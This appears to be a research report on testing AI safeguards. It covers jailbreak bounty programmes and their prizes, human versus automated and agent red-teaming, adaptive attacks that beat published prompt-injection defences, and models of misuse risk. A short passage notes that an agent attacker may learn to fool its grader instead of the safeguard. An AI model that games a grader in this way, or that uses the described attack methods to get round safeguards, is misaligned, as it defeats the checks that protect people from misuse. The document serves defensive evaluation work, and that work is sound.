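The cost of finding some software flaws fell sharply in 2026. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested whether seven publicly available AI models could find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July, a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI bug-finding and already knew the flaw existed.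 An attacker would also have to pay to search code that has no such flaw.

People without training can find real flaws too. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer.

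It is less clear that AI has lowered the price of the best exploits. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that brokers' prices have risen despite better tools because buyers pay for flaws that current tools can't find. AISLE is another vendor, but Crowdfense's top prices fit its argument. ForkLog attributes high prices to Apple and Google updating their phones more often, which shortens the life of exploits and increases brokers' risk. Under either explanation, the cost of finding an ordinary flaw could fall while the price of a rare one rises.

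Xint's results also show how quickly an unclaimed reward can become outdated as evidence. A $350 reward for that V8 flaw might have gone unclaimed in the spring if attackers had relied on the earlier models. By September, someone could have claimed it with about $4 of computing. A company that uses an unclaimed reward as evidence should therefore say when testers last tried to claim it and what tools they had.

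### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

By August 2024, Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to report safety problems in its released models. That month, it announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would pay invited testers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) quoted a statement that there was "a broad recognition" that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent.

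HackerOne, the bounty company that ran the February 2025 public challenge with Anthropic, describes the two advertised prizes in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks would get $10,000, and the first to pass them with one universal jailbreak would get $20,000. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000, well above the $30,000 total for these two prizes.

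Anthropic (2025) then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme, again invitation-only, ended on 18 May 2025, and participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4 a few days later.

OpenAI's programmes have used a fixed set of questions about biological or chemical dangers. The table shows the main terms.

| Programme | Who could take part | Requirement for the top prize | Top prize |
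|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Invited testers | Universal jailbreak on a set number of questions | Up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The public | One method for all eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited testers | Verified universal jailbreak | Up to $25,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Accepted applicants | One prompt for all ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Accepted applicants | One prompt for all ten questions | $25,000 |
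| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Accepted applicants | One prompt for all five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreak of a preset biological challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's bounty programme for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) each offered an additional $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. A jailbreak prompt had to work from a new conversation without triggering moderation, and only the first universal jailbreak would earn the full $25,000.

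In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people entered earlier, how many hours they worked or whether anyone won.

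That makes the higher prize hard to interpret. In Schechter's scheme, the reward rises because nobody has claimed it. OpenAI might have doubled its reward for that reason, to attract more experienced testers, or because it considered a biological jailbreak of a newer model more dangerous.

The drop from ten questions to five could also have made the same $25,000 prize easier to win, even if the safeguards had not changed. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time.

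In July 2026, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but the announcement did not state a reward. Its ordinary security bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's computer systems and code, and excludes jailbreaks. Under the rules published for that bounty in May 2026, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. It also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw without its written permission.

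### Is there a trade in jailbreaks?

Anthropic has asked people to report universal biological jailbreaks they find on social media and forums, but that doesn't show that anyone is buying them. There is no known price list for jailbreaks to compare with Crowdfense's list for exploits, and individual jailbreakers often publish their prompts for free.

One reason to expect lower prices for jailbreaks is that the company running a closed model can block a method for every user at once. Suppose a buyer would gain $10,000 a month from either an exploit or a jailbreak. An exploit that lasted 6.9 years would be worth about $828,000, before discounting later gains. A jailbreak that the company blocked two weeks after its first working use would be worth about $4,600. The exploit would be worth about 180 times as much, even if both took equally long to find.

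A low price for jailbreaks would be weak evidence of poor safeguards. It might mean that jailbreaks were easy to find, that companies fixed them quickly or that few people wanted to buy them. A high price would be just as ambiguous, because a buyer might be paying for secrecy. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for secrecy by giving a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest if the method is already public.

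### What an unclaimed prize proves

A tester who cares only about money should enter if

q × R > w × h,

where q is the chance of winning, R is the prize, w is the value of an hour of the tester's time and h is the number of hours needed. A $25,000 prize with a 5% chance of winning is worth $1,250 to the tester, or 12.5 hours at $100 an hour. If the prize goes unclaimed, it may simply be that everyone stopped after 12.5 hours.

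| Chance of winning | Hours worth spending on $25,000 | Hours worth spending on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 125 |
| 50% | 125 | 250 |
| 100% | 250 | 500 |

Only someone certain of winning would do $25,000 worth of work for a $25,000 prize. Strong competitors and unclear rules make winning less likely. Doubling the prize doubles the hours worth spending only if it doesn't attract more competitors.

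Suppose a single $25,000 prize goes unclaimed, and testers work only for money and judge their chances correctly. Each tester does work worth no more than their chance of winning multiplied by the prize. Those chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so the testers together do at most $25,000 worth of work, or 250 hours at $100 an hour. If nobody succeeds in 250 hours, the rule of three gives an average of at least 83 hours per jailbreak, at 95% confidence. The most the unclaimed prize could prove is therefore that a jailbreak takes at least about $8,300 worth of work on average, a third of the prize. Even this figure assumes that every hour of testing had the same chance of success.

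Entrants who work for reasons other than prize money can provide much stronger evidence than the size of the prizes suggests. Many participants in the February 2025 challenge started before Anthropic announced any prizes. Together they and the other participants spent about 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid $55,000, or roughly $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost $370,000, so anyone using that rate to estimate effort from the prizes would have guessed too low by a factor of nearly seven.

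We also can't tell from an unclaimed prize what would have happened if more people had taken part. Restricting entry may keep dangerous results private, but it can exclude a talented jailbreaker who has no affiliation or won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. Schechter wanted to let anyone with the talent try, because the cost to break depends on the cheapest attacker.

### What a claimed prize proves

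When someone wins a prize, the company learns that a break is possible under its rules. The amount it pays may be higher or lower than the cost of the winner's work. A tester who needed ten hours, worth $1,000, would still collect the full $25,000. Another might spend 400 hours, worth $40,000, because winning would help them get a job or build their reputation. Ozment treats reputation as part of the reward and suggests that companies use it to attract testers.

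A claimed prize doesn't show what a criminal would have to pay. Schechter's upper limit assumes that testers would sell an exploit to a criminal for the same price they would accept from the company. Many testers would refuse, and others would want extra money for the legal risk. A criminal working without their help might be much less skilled than the prize winner. The prize is a better guide to cost when the same people would sell to either buyer, which is more plausible when the other buyer is a spyware broker than when it is someone planning a biological attack.

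The winner's hours are also an incomplete measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. Suppose one tester finds a jailbreak after 40 hours, a second gives up after 60 and a third gives up after 100. The winner's time alone suggests that a jailbreak takes 40 hours. But the testers worked a combined 200 hours to find one jailbreak, so if they were equally able and had the same chance of success in every hour, the best estimate of the average time per jailbreak is 200 hours. At $100 an hour, the two estimates are $4,000 and $20,000.

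To calculate the second figure, a company has to record how long everyone worked, including those who found nothing, and when each tester made each finding. The timing matters because a jailbreak found in the hundredth hour suggests greater difficulty than one found in the first. Separate results for testers who had already broken a similar system would show whether they were much faster than the rest. The company should also report the version of the safeguards and the dates of any repairs, because adding up hours spent on different versions would hide any improvement.

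Ozment recommends keeping the exact number of testers secret during an auction, so that they cannot easily agree to hold back their reports until the reward rises. But he also suggests having them register with the third party, which would then know how many were taking part. After the auction, it could publish the number of entrants, how many hours they worked and when they made each finding. A company with a private bounty could do the same without revealing any jailbreaks.

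## Should labs rely on expert red-teamers or automated attack suites?

A company can test its safeguards by paying skilled people to attack them, as bounty programmes do, or by running an automated attack suite that tries many attacks on a model and scores the results. Skilled people are good at inventing attacks but slow at repeating them, while most suites can only run attacks that somebody has already invented. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, began inventing some attacks too.

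### One expert against a random search

The dollar estimates on FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard come from an automated test of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. Timm and colleagues also tested the same models with 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer had picked by hand. The table shows how many in each set were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal | Expert's rate relative to random |
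|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 12 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Unknown |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many combinations. The expert also found many more jailbreaks that worked in three or more domains.

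Much of the expert's advantage came from relying on a few techniques that raise the success rate, whereas the random draws included many that make no difference or make an attack worse. But Timm and colleagues used the results of the random search to measure how much each technique helped. A program could do the same calculation and favour the better techniques in a second round, which would close some of the gap without an expert.

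An expert's knowledge saves little money on a weakly defended model. Random search cost FAR.AI $58 per jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini, so an expert could save at most that much on each one.

Neither method jailbroke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to about six in 1,000 combinations like the expert's could still work on those models, compared with up to three in 1,000 random ones. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better against strong safeguards.

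Timm and colleagues also checked whether the two methods exposed the same weak areas. They ranked ten cases, Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, by average success rate, once for the random attacks and once for the expert's. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They conclude that the expert made better use of the weaknesses the random search had exposed rather than finding different ones. If they are right, a company can use a cheap random search to decide which domains need work.

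With only ten cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to nearly 1. The experiment's design also makes agreement more likely. Both methods drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could reveal a weakness to any other technique. Both also ranked domains, and those rankings could match even if the expert's attacks worked for quite different reasons than the automated ones.

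The expert also worked under restrictions. FAR.AI required the attacks to be spread evenly over 23 basic ways of presenting a request, and the expert did not tailor them to any model or domain. All the attacks were static, so the expert never adjusted one after seeing a refusal. The experiment therefore measured what one person already knew about jailbreaks, but not the ability to learn from a refusal, which is a main reason for hiring an expert. Another expert might have done much better or worse.

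### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers that learn. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. One automated method uses the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text. Another trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for better attacks. A third keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

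| Defence | What it does | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction designed to block attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
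| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attacks also got past the remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, in every case the researchers tried.

MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues also got rates as low as 1% when they ran fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The fixed attacks scored low because they did not adapt to the defences, which were the same in both tests.

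On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people in one respect, because a single success by anyone counted. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance on a given scenario, there would be a 99% chance of at least one success. Still, the software missed attacks that people could find with less information. Against the filters, for example, the search had access to the classifier's confidence score for each attempt.

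The evidence is less direct for jailbreaks of commercial models. Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads for its user. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The researchers tested each defence separately, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers. The researchers also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. A company therefore can't judge from a 96% attack success rate alone whether the defence would stop an attacker with $5,000.

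In February 2026, AISI showed that automated attacks could also produce universal jailbreaks for some of the most strongly defended commercial systems.

### What a standing suite offers

An expert's result is hard to repeat. The same person may be tired, better practised or luckier next time, and two experts may test two models in different ways. A fixed automated suite runs the same attacks on every model, so a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

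Gray Swan uses this approach for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Its chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models. On biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they do not end up in models' training data.

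Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests, so its suite depends on people to invent them. It has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. In October 2026 it relaunched them with $300,000 in prizes and a focus on AI agents, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), another public comparison, appeared on 1 December. It introduces a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without any classifiers, since an attacker could run them the same way.

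The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. This is sensible for people choosing a product, but a combined score can hide a weak safeguard. If refusals of harmful requests counted for 70% of the score and answers to harmless ones for 30%, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90.5. A model that refused 89% and answered 94% would get the same score, although it complied with more than twice as many harmful requests (11% rather than 5%).

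Software also makes broad coverage easier. In September 2026, the data company Scale AI ran 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks on six models, covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. People wrote the prompts, and a language model judged the answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst-scoring model, which was open-weight, gave harmful help on 44% of the prompts. The two best closed models did so on less than 1%, or at most 18 prompts each. A few days of expert work would probably not have covered so many kinds of request, and might have missed the few prompts that worked on those two models.

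Automated suites are most useful for catching regressions, where a new version fails against an attack that an older one resisted. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so anyone who looked only at biology would have wrongly concluded that the safeguards had improved overall.

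Small regressions take many attempts to detect. If a new version's true break rate rises from 1% to 2%, a company needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. One person would need about 20 hours per version at the 114 attempts an hour that Anthropic's bounty testers averaged. Software can send the same prompts in parallel, on every release. Cisco's *proprietary problems* recommends that companies publish success rates for each family of attack with each model release. It also suggests making deployment depend on whether results have worsened for the top three attack procedures and types of content.

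### How a model can score well and still fall

FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks for versions of both, often within hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's attacks, so FAR.AI and AISI may have tested different versions.

An automated suite contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of and turned into software. The Safety Index leaves more sophisticated techniques to later versions, and FAR.AI's suite has no adaptive attacks. Developers can also train their models on any public attack. A good score then shows that they have dealt with those attacks, which is worth knowing, but the next attacker may use something else. Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests can give developers a false sense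 of security for this reason. Zou has a commercial interest, because Gray Swan sells the alternative, but the results for the 12 published defences support him.

Adding more attacks does not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which a large set of automated attacks could be one attack repeated many times. Training on more of these attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. If 10,000 successful prompts are variants of three ideas, the lab has learned about three weaknesses, and a suite built from those prompts will mostly test those three. Counting distinct kinds of failure is more informative than counting successful prompts.

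A related problem is that averages over many attackers hide differences in skill. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these broke a model. About three-quarters of the participants never broke anything, while the 1,179 who did averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Some people may have sent only a few messages, but the fact that so few succeeded also suggests very unequal skill. The contest's score for each model, which ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, is an average over all participants, so a skilled attacker's chances would be higher.

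### AI agents as red-teamers

An AI agent can read a refusal and try something different, as a person does, and it can continue without tiring. The *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark tests this in 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on its first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds in which it could see earlier replies and change its approach.

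Part of that increase could come from repeated attempts rather than learning. The defending model treated each attempt as new, so an attacker with a 1% chance per round and no ability to learn would still have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 rounds. To separate learning from persistence, researchers would need to compare the adaptive attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing the replies. The benchmark's other main result is more convincing. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a company that relies on a single AI attacker will miss many of them.

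Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red, an internal AI attacker it considered too effective to release, both to test its safeguards and to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. That training may not help against jailbreaks such as AISI's, which are a different kind of attack.

The strongest results come from Anvil, a red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude and announced in November. Anvil looks for weaknesses in safeguards on its own, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In tests of biological safeguards, it found a more serious jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 combinations, and matched them in the other. In one bounty programme, people had worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones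 for three others. In cybersecurity, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) appears to describe the same system, and reports that the system found weaknesses in the classifiers within 48 hours. That let Anthropic bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027.

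Anthropic also tested whether attackers could get a model to leak its private reasoning. Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Requests are a poor measure of cost because Anvil may do a lot of computing between them, but the difference is so large that Anvil was probably still cheaper. At 114 requests an hour and $150 an hour, 102,200 requests would take a person about 900 hours and cost about $134,000. Anvil's requests would have had to cost more than $300 each to match that.

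In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones. A year later, that is no longer a safe assumption. Anthropic chose the tests and built both the attacker and the safeguards, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. If the results hold up, human hours will also become a less reliable measure of how hard a safeguard is to break, because a real attacker may be able to use an agent too. An agent might need only a few hours to break a safeguard that withstood 430 hours of human work.

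Agents and people still have different strengths. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions researchers write for each group. People can use their judgement to turn a description of the situation into a strategy, but they work with simple interfaces and targets. Agents need detailed instructions about methods, but they can attack any model through any interface.

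The same paper notes that human red-teamers' results are usually graded afterwards, whereas an agent uses the grader's score to decide what to try next. This makes grading errors more dangerous, because an agent that keeps whatever scores well may learn to fool the grader instead of the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic graders could be fooled this way, and checked all their successful attacks by hand. A subject expert should also check an agent's most serious findings by hand. For cyber tests, Oathout and colleagues recommend letting the model write and run code, as a real attacker would, and having specialists judge whether what it built is dangerous.

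### Dividing the work

Experts' time is best spent looking for kinds of failure that no suite tests for. They should have help from software, as the experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage classifier did. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests leaving the programming to agents, while people decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence, so that they do not waste time working out how it operates.

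When an expert finds a jailbreak, software can turn it into many variants. Testing these variants is useful because a company can easily block the exact prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources but adapted them because it expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts. It found that the ideas behind those prompts often still worked in a new form. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers turn every jailbreak their red teams find into a reusable template for later tests.

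The company can then run the variants on every release. Suppose experts have found 20 kinds of failure and the company releases ten versions a year. If rechecking each failure by hand takes two hours per version, experts would spend 400 hours a year, which costs $60,000 at $150 an hour. Software could run 100 variants of each failure on every version, or 20,000 attempts a year, for $2,000 at ten cents each. The company should withhold some variants from the people who train the model. Otherwise a perfect score may show only that the model has learned those particular prompts.

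Even unseen variants of an attack test only a known weakness, so after a repair the company needs new experts to attack the whole system again. The original experts know the system well and can quickly check whether a small change makes their method work again, but they are likely to return to ideas that worked before. A new team brings different habits. The repair may also have created a new weakness that no earlier attack would test.

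If two teams don't share their findings, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds ten, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If its ten are also about a third of all the failures that exist, there are about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy failures first, which increases the overlap. If the lists barely overlap, the company should expect further testing to find many more failures.

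At least one team should come from outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply expertise that the company lacks.

### Where to spend more

The case for spending more on automated attacks is strongest when a model still fails simple ones. An expert who found 385 ways into Grok 4.5 mostly confirmed what a simple random search had already shown. Until the developer fixes those weaknesses, more expert time would add little. Automation is also the only practical way to keep up with releases. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and no expert team could have spent weeks on each.

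Once a model passes the automated suite, labs should spend any additional money on attackers who adapt. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and another 1,000 fixed attacks of the same kind would probably not have separated them. A few weeks of expert work might have, and could also have found a weakness the developers did not know about. The same applies to harms where one success could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, because a low average success rate is little reassurance if one unusual method works every time.

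Agents such as Anvil strengthen the case for adaptive testing and give labs less reason to pay people to do all of it. If an agent can match 430 hours of human work in two days, a company could run it on every major release and save its experts for the systems the agent fails to break. The company should still have some experts attack the same target as the agent without seeing its results. If they keep finding failures the agent missed, they are worth more of the budget. If they stop, the money may be better spent on a second agent built on a different model.

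## How does the difficulty of a jailbreak bear on the risk of misuse?

An expert red team, human or automated, measures how hard a safeguard is to break. To estimate the risk of misuse, a company also needs to know how many dangerous people could get hold of a jailbreak and how much it would help them. A jailbreak that takes a skilled team a month to find may add almost no risk if nobody else learns of it, but it may undo most of the safeguard's benefit if someone posts it online.

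### From a jailbreak to harm

For a jailbreak to lead to harm, someone has to want to cause harm and make a serious attempt. They have to find or obtain a working jailbreak before the company stops them, and the model's answers have to improve their chances of causing harm compared with the best alternative help available. Researchers call this improvement uplift.

Attackers differ so much that it makes sense to estimate the risk from each class separately and add up the results. The expected harm that the model adds in a year is

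Σ N × a × g × u × D.

For each class of attacker, N is the number of people who want to cause the harm, and a is the average number of serious attempts each makes in a year. g is the chance of getting a working jailbreak before the company steps in, u is the uplift, and D is the harm from a successful attempt. Red-teaming mainly provides evidence about g.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar product to estimate the risk from cyberattacks and separates three ways that AI can increase it. Attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, or attackers may be able to target larger and better-defended victims. The formula above includes only the change in success rate, so it can understate the risk. If a jailbreak doubled the number of attacks, raised their success rate by 50% and increased the average damage by 20%, the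 total harm would be 3.6 times as high.

### A safeguard that experts beat

In this hypothetical example, a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and three groups make serious attempts. A few skilled jailbreakers get past the safeguard 90% of the time, trained scientists 5% of the time, and novices 1%. The jailbreakers and scientists gain more from the model's answers than the novices do. If someone publishes the jailbreak, everyone gets past the safeguard 90% of the time.

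| Attackers | Attempts a year | Uplift (percentage points) | Added harm, no safeguard | Added harm, jailbreak kept private | Added harm, jailbreak published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled jailbreakers | 2 | 0.5 | $10 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Trained scientists | 10 | 0.5 | $50 million | $2.5 million | $45 million |
| Novices | 200 | 0.1 | $200 million | $2 million | $180 million |
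| Total | 212 | | $260 million | $13.5 million | $234 million |

While the jailbreak stays private, the safeguard removes 95% of the added harm, even though experts nearly always beat it. Once the jailbreak is published, the safeguard removes only 10%. An expert red team would report the same 90% success rate in both cases, so a company cannot determine which situation it is in from that result alone.

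### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can first argue that its model cannot give dangerous help. Once the model can, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep that help from attackers.

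*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical company that wants to show that expected harm stays below a threshold. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts as serious if they spend more than two weeks on it.

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers, starting with the requests they find easiest, and the company records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Banning the testers would interrupt their search, so the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a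 new account. A separate red team estimates that time by trying to get around the company's identity checks.

These results show how much the safeguards delay an attacker. If E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r answers, and Q is the number of requests a day that an attacker would make of the unguarded model, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The expected harm in a year is

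A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where A is the total number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The risk that the model adds is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the model.

A simplified example shows how the delay reduces the risk. Suppose that 100 attackers try each year, and that an attacker with the unguarded model needs 60 days and 120 answers to reach a 1% chance of success. Without the model, reaching that chance takes 240 days. Fifty of the attackers give up before day 60, another 30 before day 120 and another 15 before day 240, which leaves five who go on longer. Suppose also that anyone who gives up before reaching the 1% chance has no chance of success.

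Without the model, five attempts a year last long enough to have the 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. With the unguarded model, 50 attempts last long enough, and the expected number is 0.5. Suppose red-teamers need half a day to get each answer past the safeguards. The 120 answers then take an extra 60 days, only 20 attackers last until day 120, and the expected number of successes is 0.2. The safeguards cut the added risk from 0.45 successes a year to 0.15. If each answer took a day and a half, the attacker would need 240 days, the same as without the model, so jailbreaking it would save no time. A universal jailbreak brings back most of the risk, because once the attacker has found it, after a week for example, the remaining answers take almost no extra time.

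### The weakest inputs

The evasion times are the best-measured part of this calculation. The number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without the AI model all come from expert surveys. Nobody can run an experiment to find out how many people would try to cause mass harm. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

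Errors in these inputs multiply. If the number of attempts, the uplift and the damage could each be three times higher or lower than the best estimate, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate could be nearly seven times too high or too low. The $13.5 million in the earlier table could then be anything from $2 million to $90 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore asks experts for ranges, draws many random values from those ranges and reports a distribution of possible risks. The distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

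The proportion of harm that a safeguard removes is more reliable than the dollar total. In the table, doubling the damage or the number of attempts in every class would double each total but leave the 95% reduction unchanged. A company can therefore have reasonable evidence that a safeguard removes most of the risk without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Experiments can improve the estimate of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A trial like this can test what a persistent novice achieves with a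 model's help, but it doesn't measure how many unpaid attackers would persist.

Refusals can also distort such experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, lists model refusals among the limitations of its virology results. If a model refuses some questions during the experiment, the measured uplift partly reflects its safeguards. Treating that figure as the unguarded model's uplift and then subtracting the safeguards' effect would count those refusals twice.

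Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. Publishing a jailbreak could make both assumptions false, because many attackers would succeed or fail with the same method and people who had never considered an attack might try one. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a company can compensate by choosing cautious values. If the values are too cautious, the estimates will cause false alarms and burden the company unnecessarily.

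### Does a jailbroken model lose ability?

The risk would be lower if jailbreaking reliably made models less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is

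(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model did not refuse.

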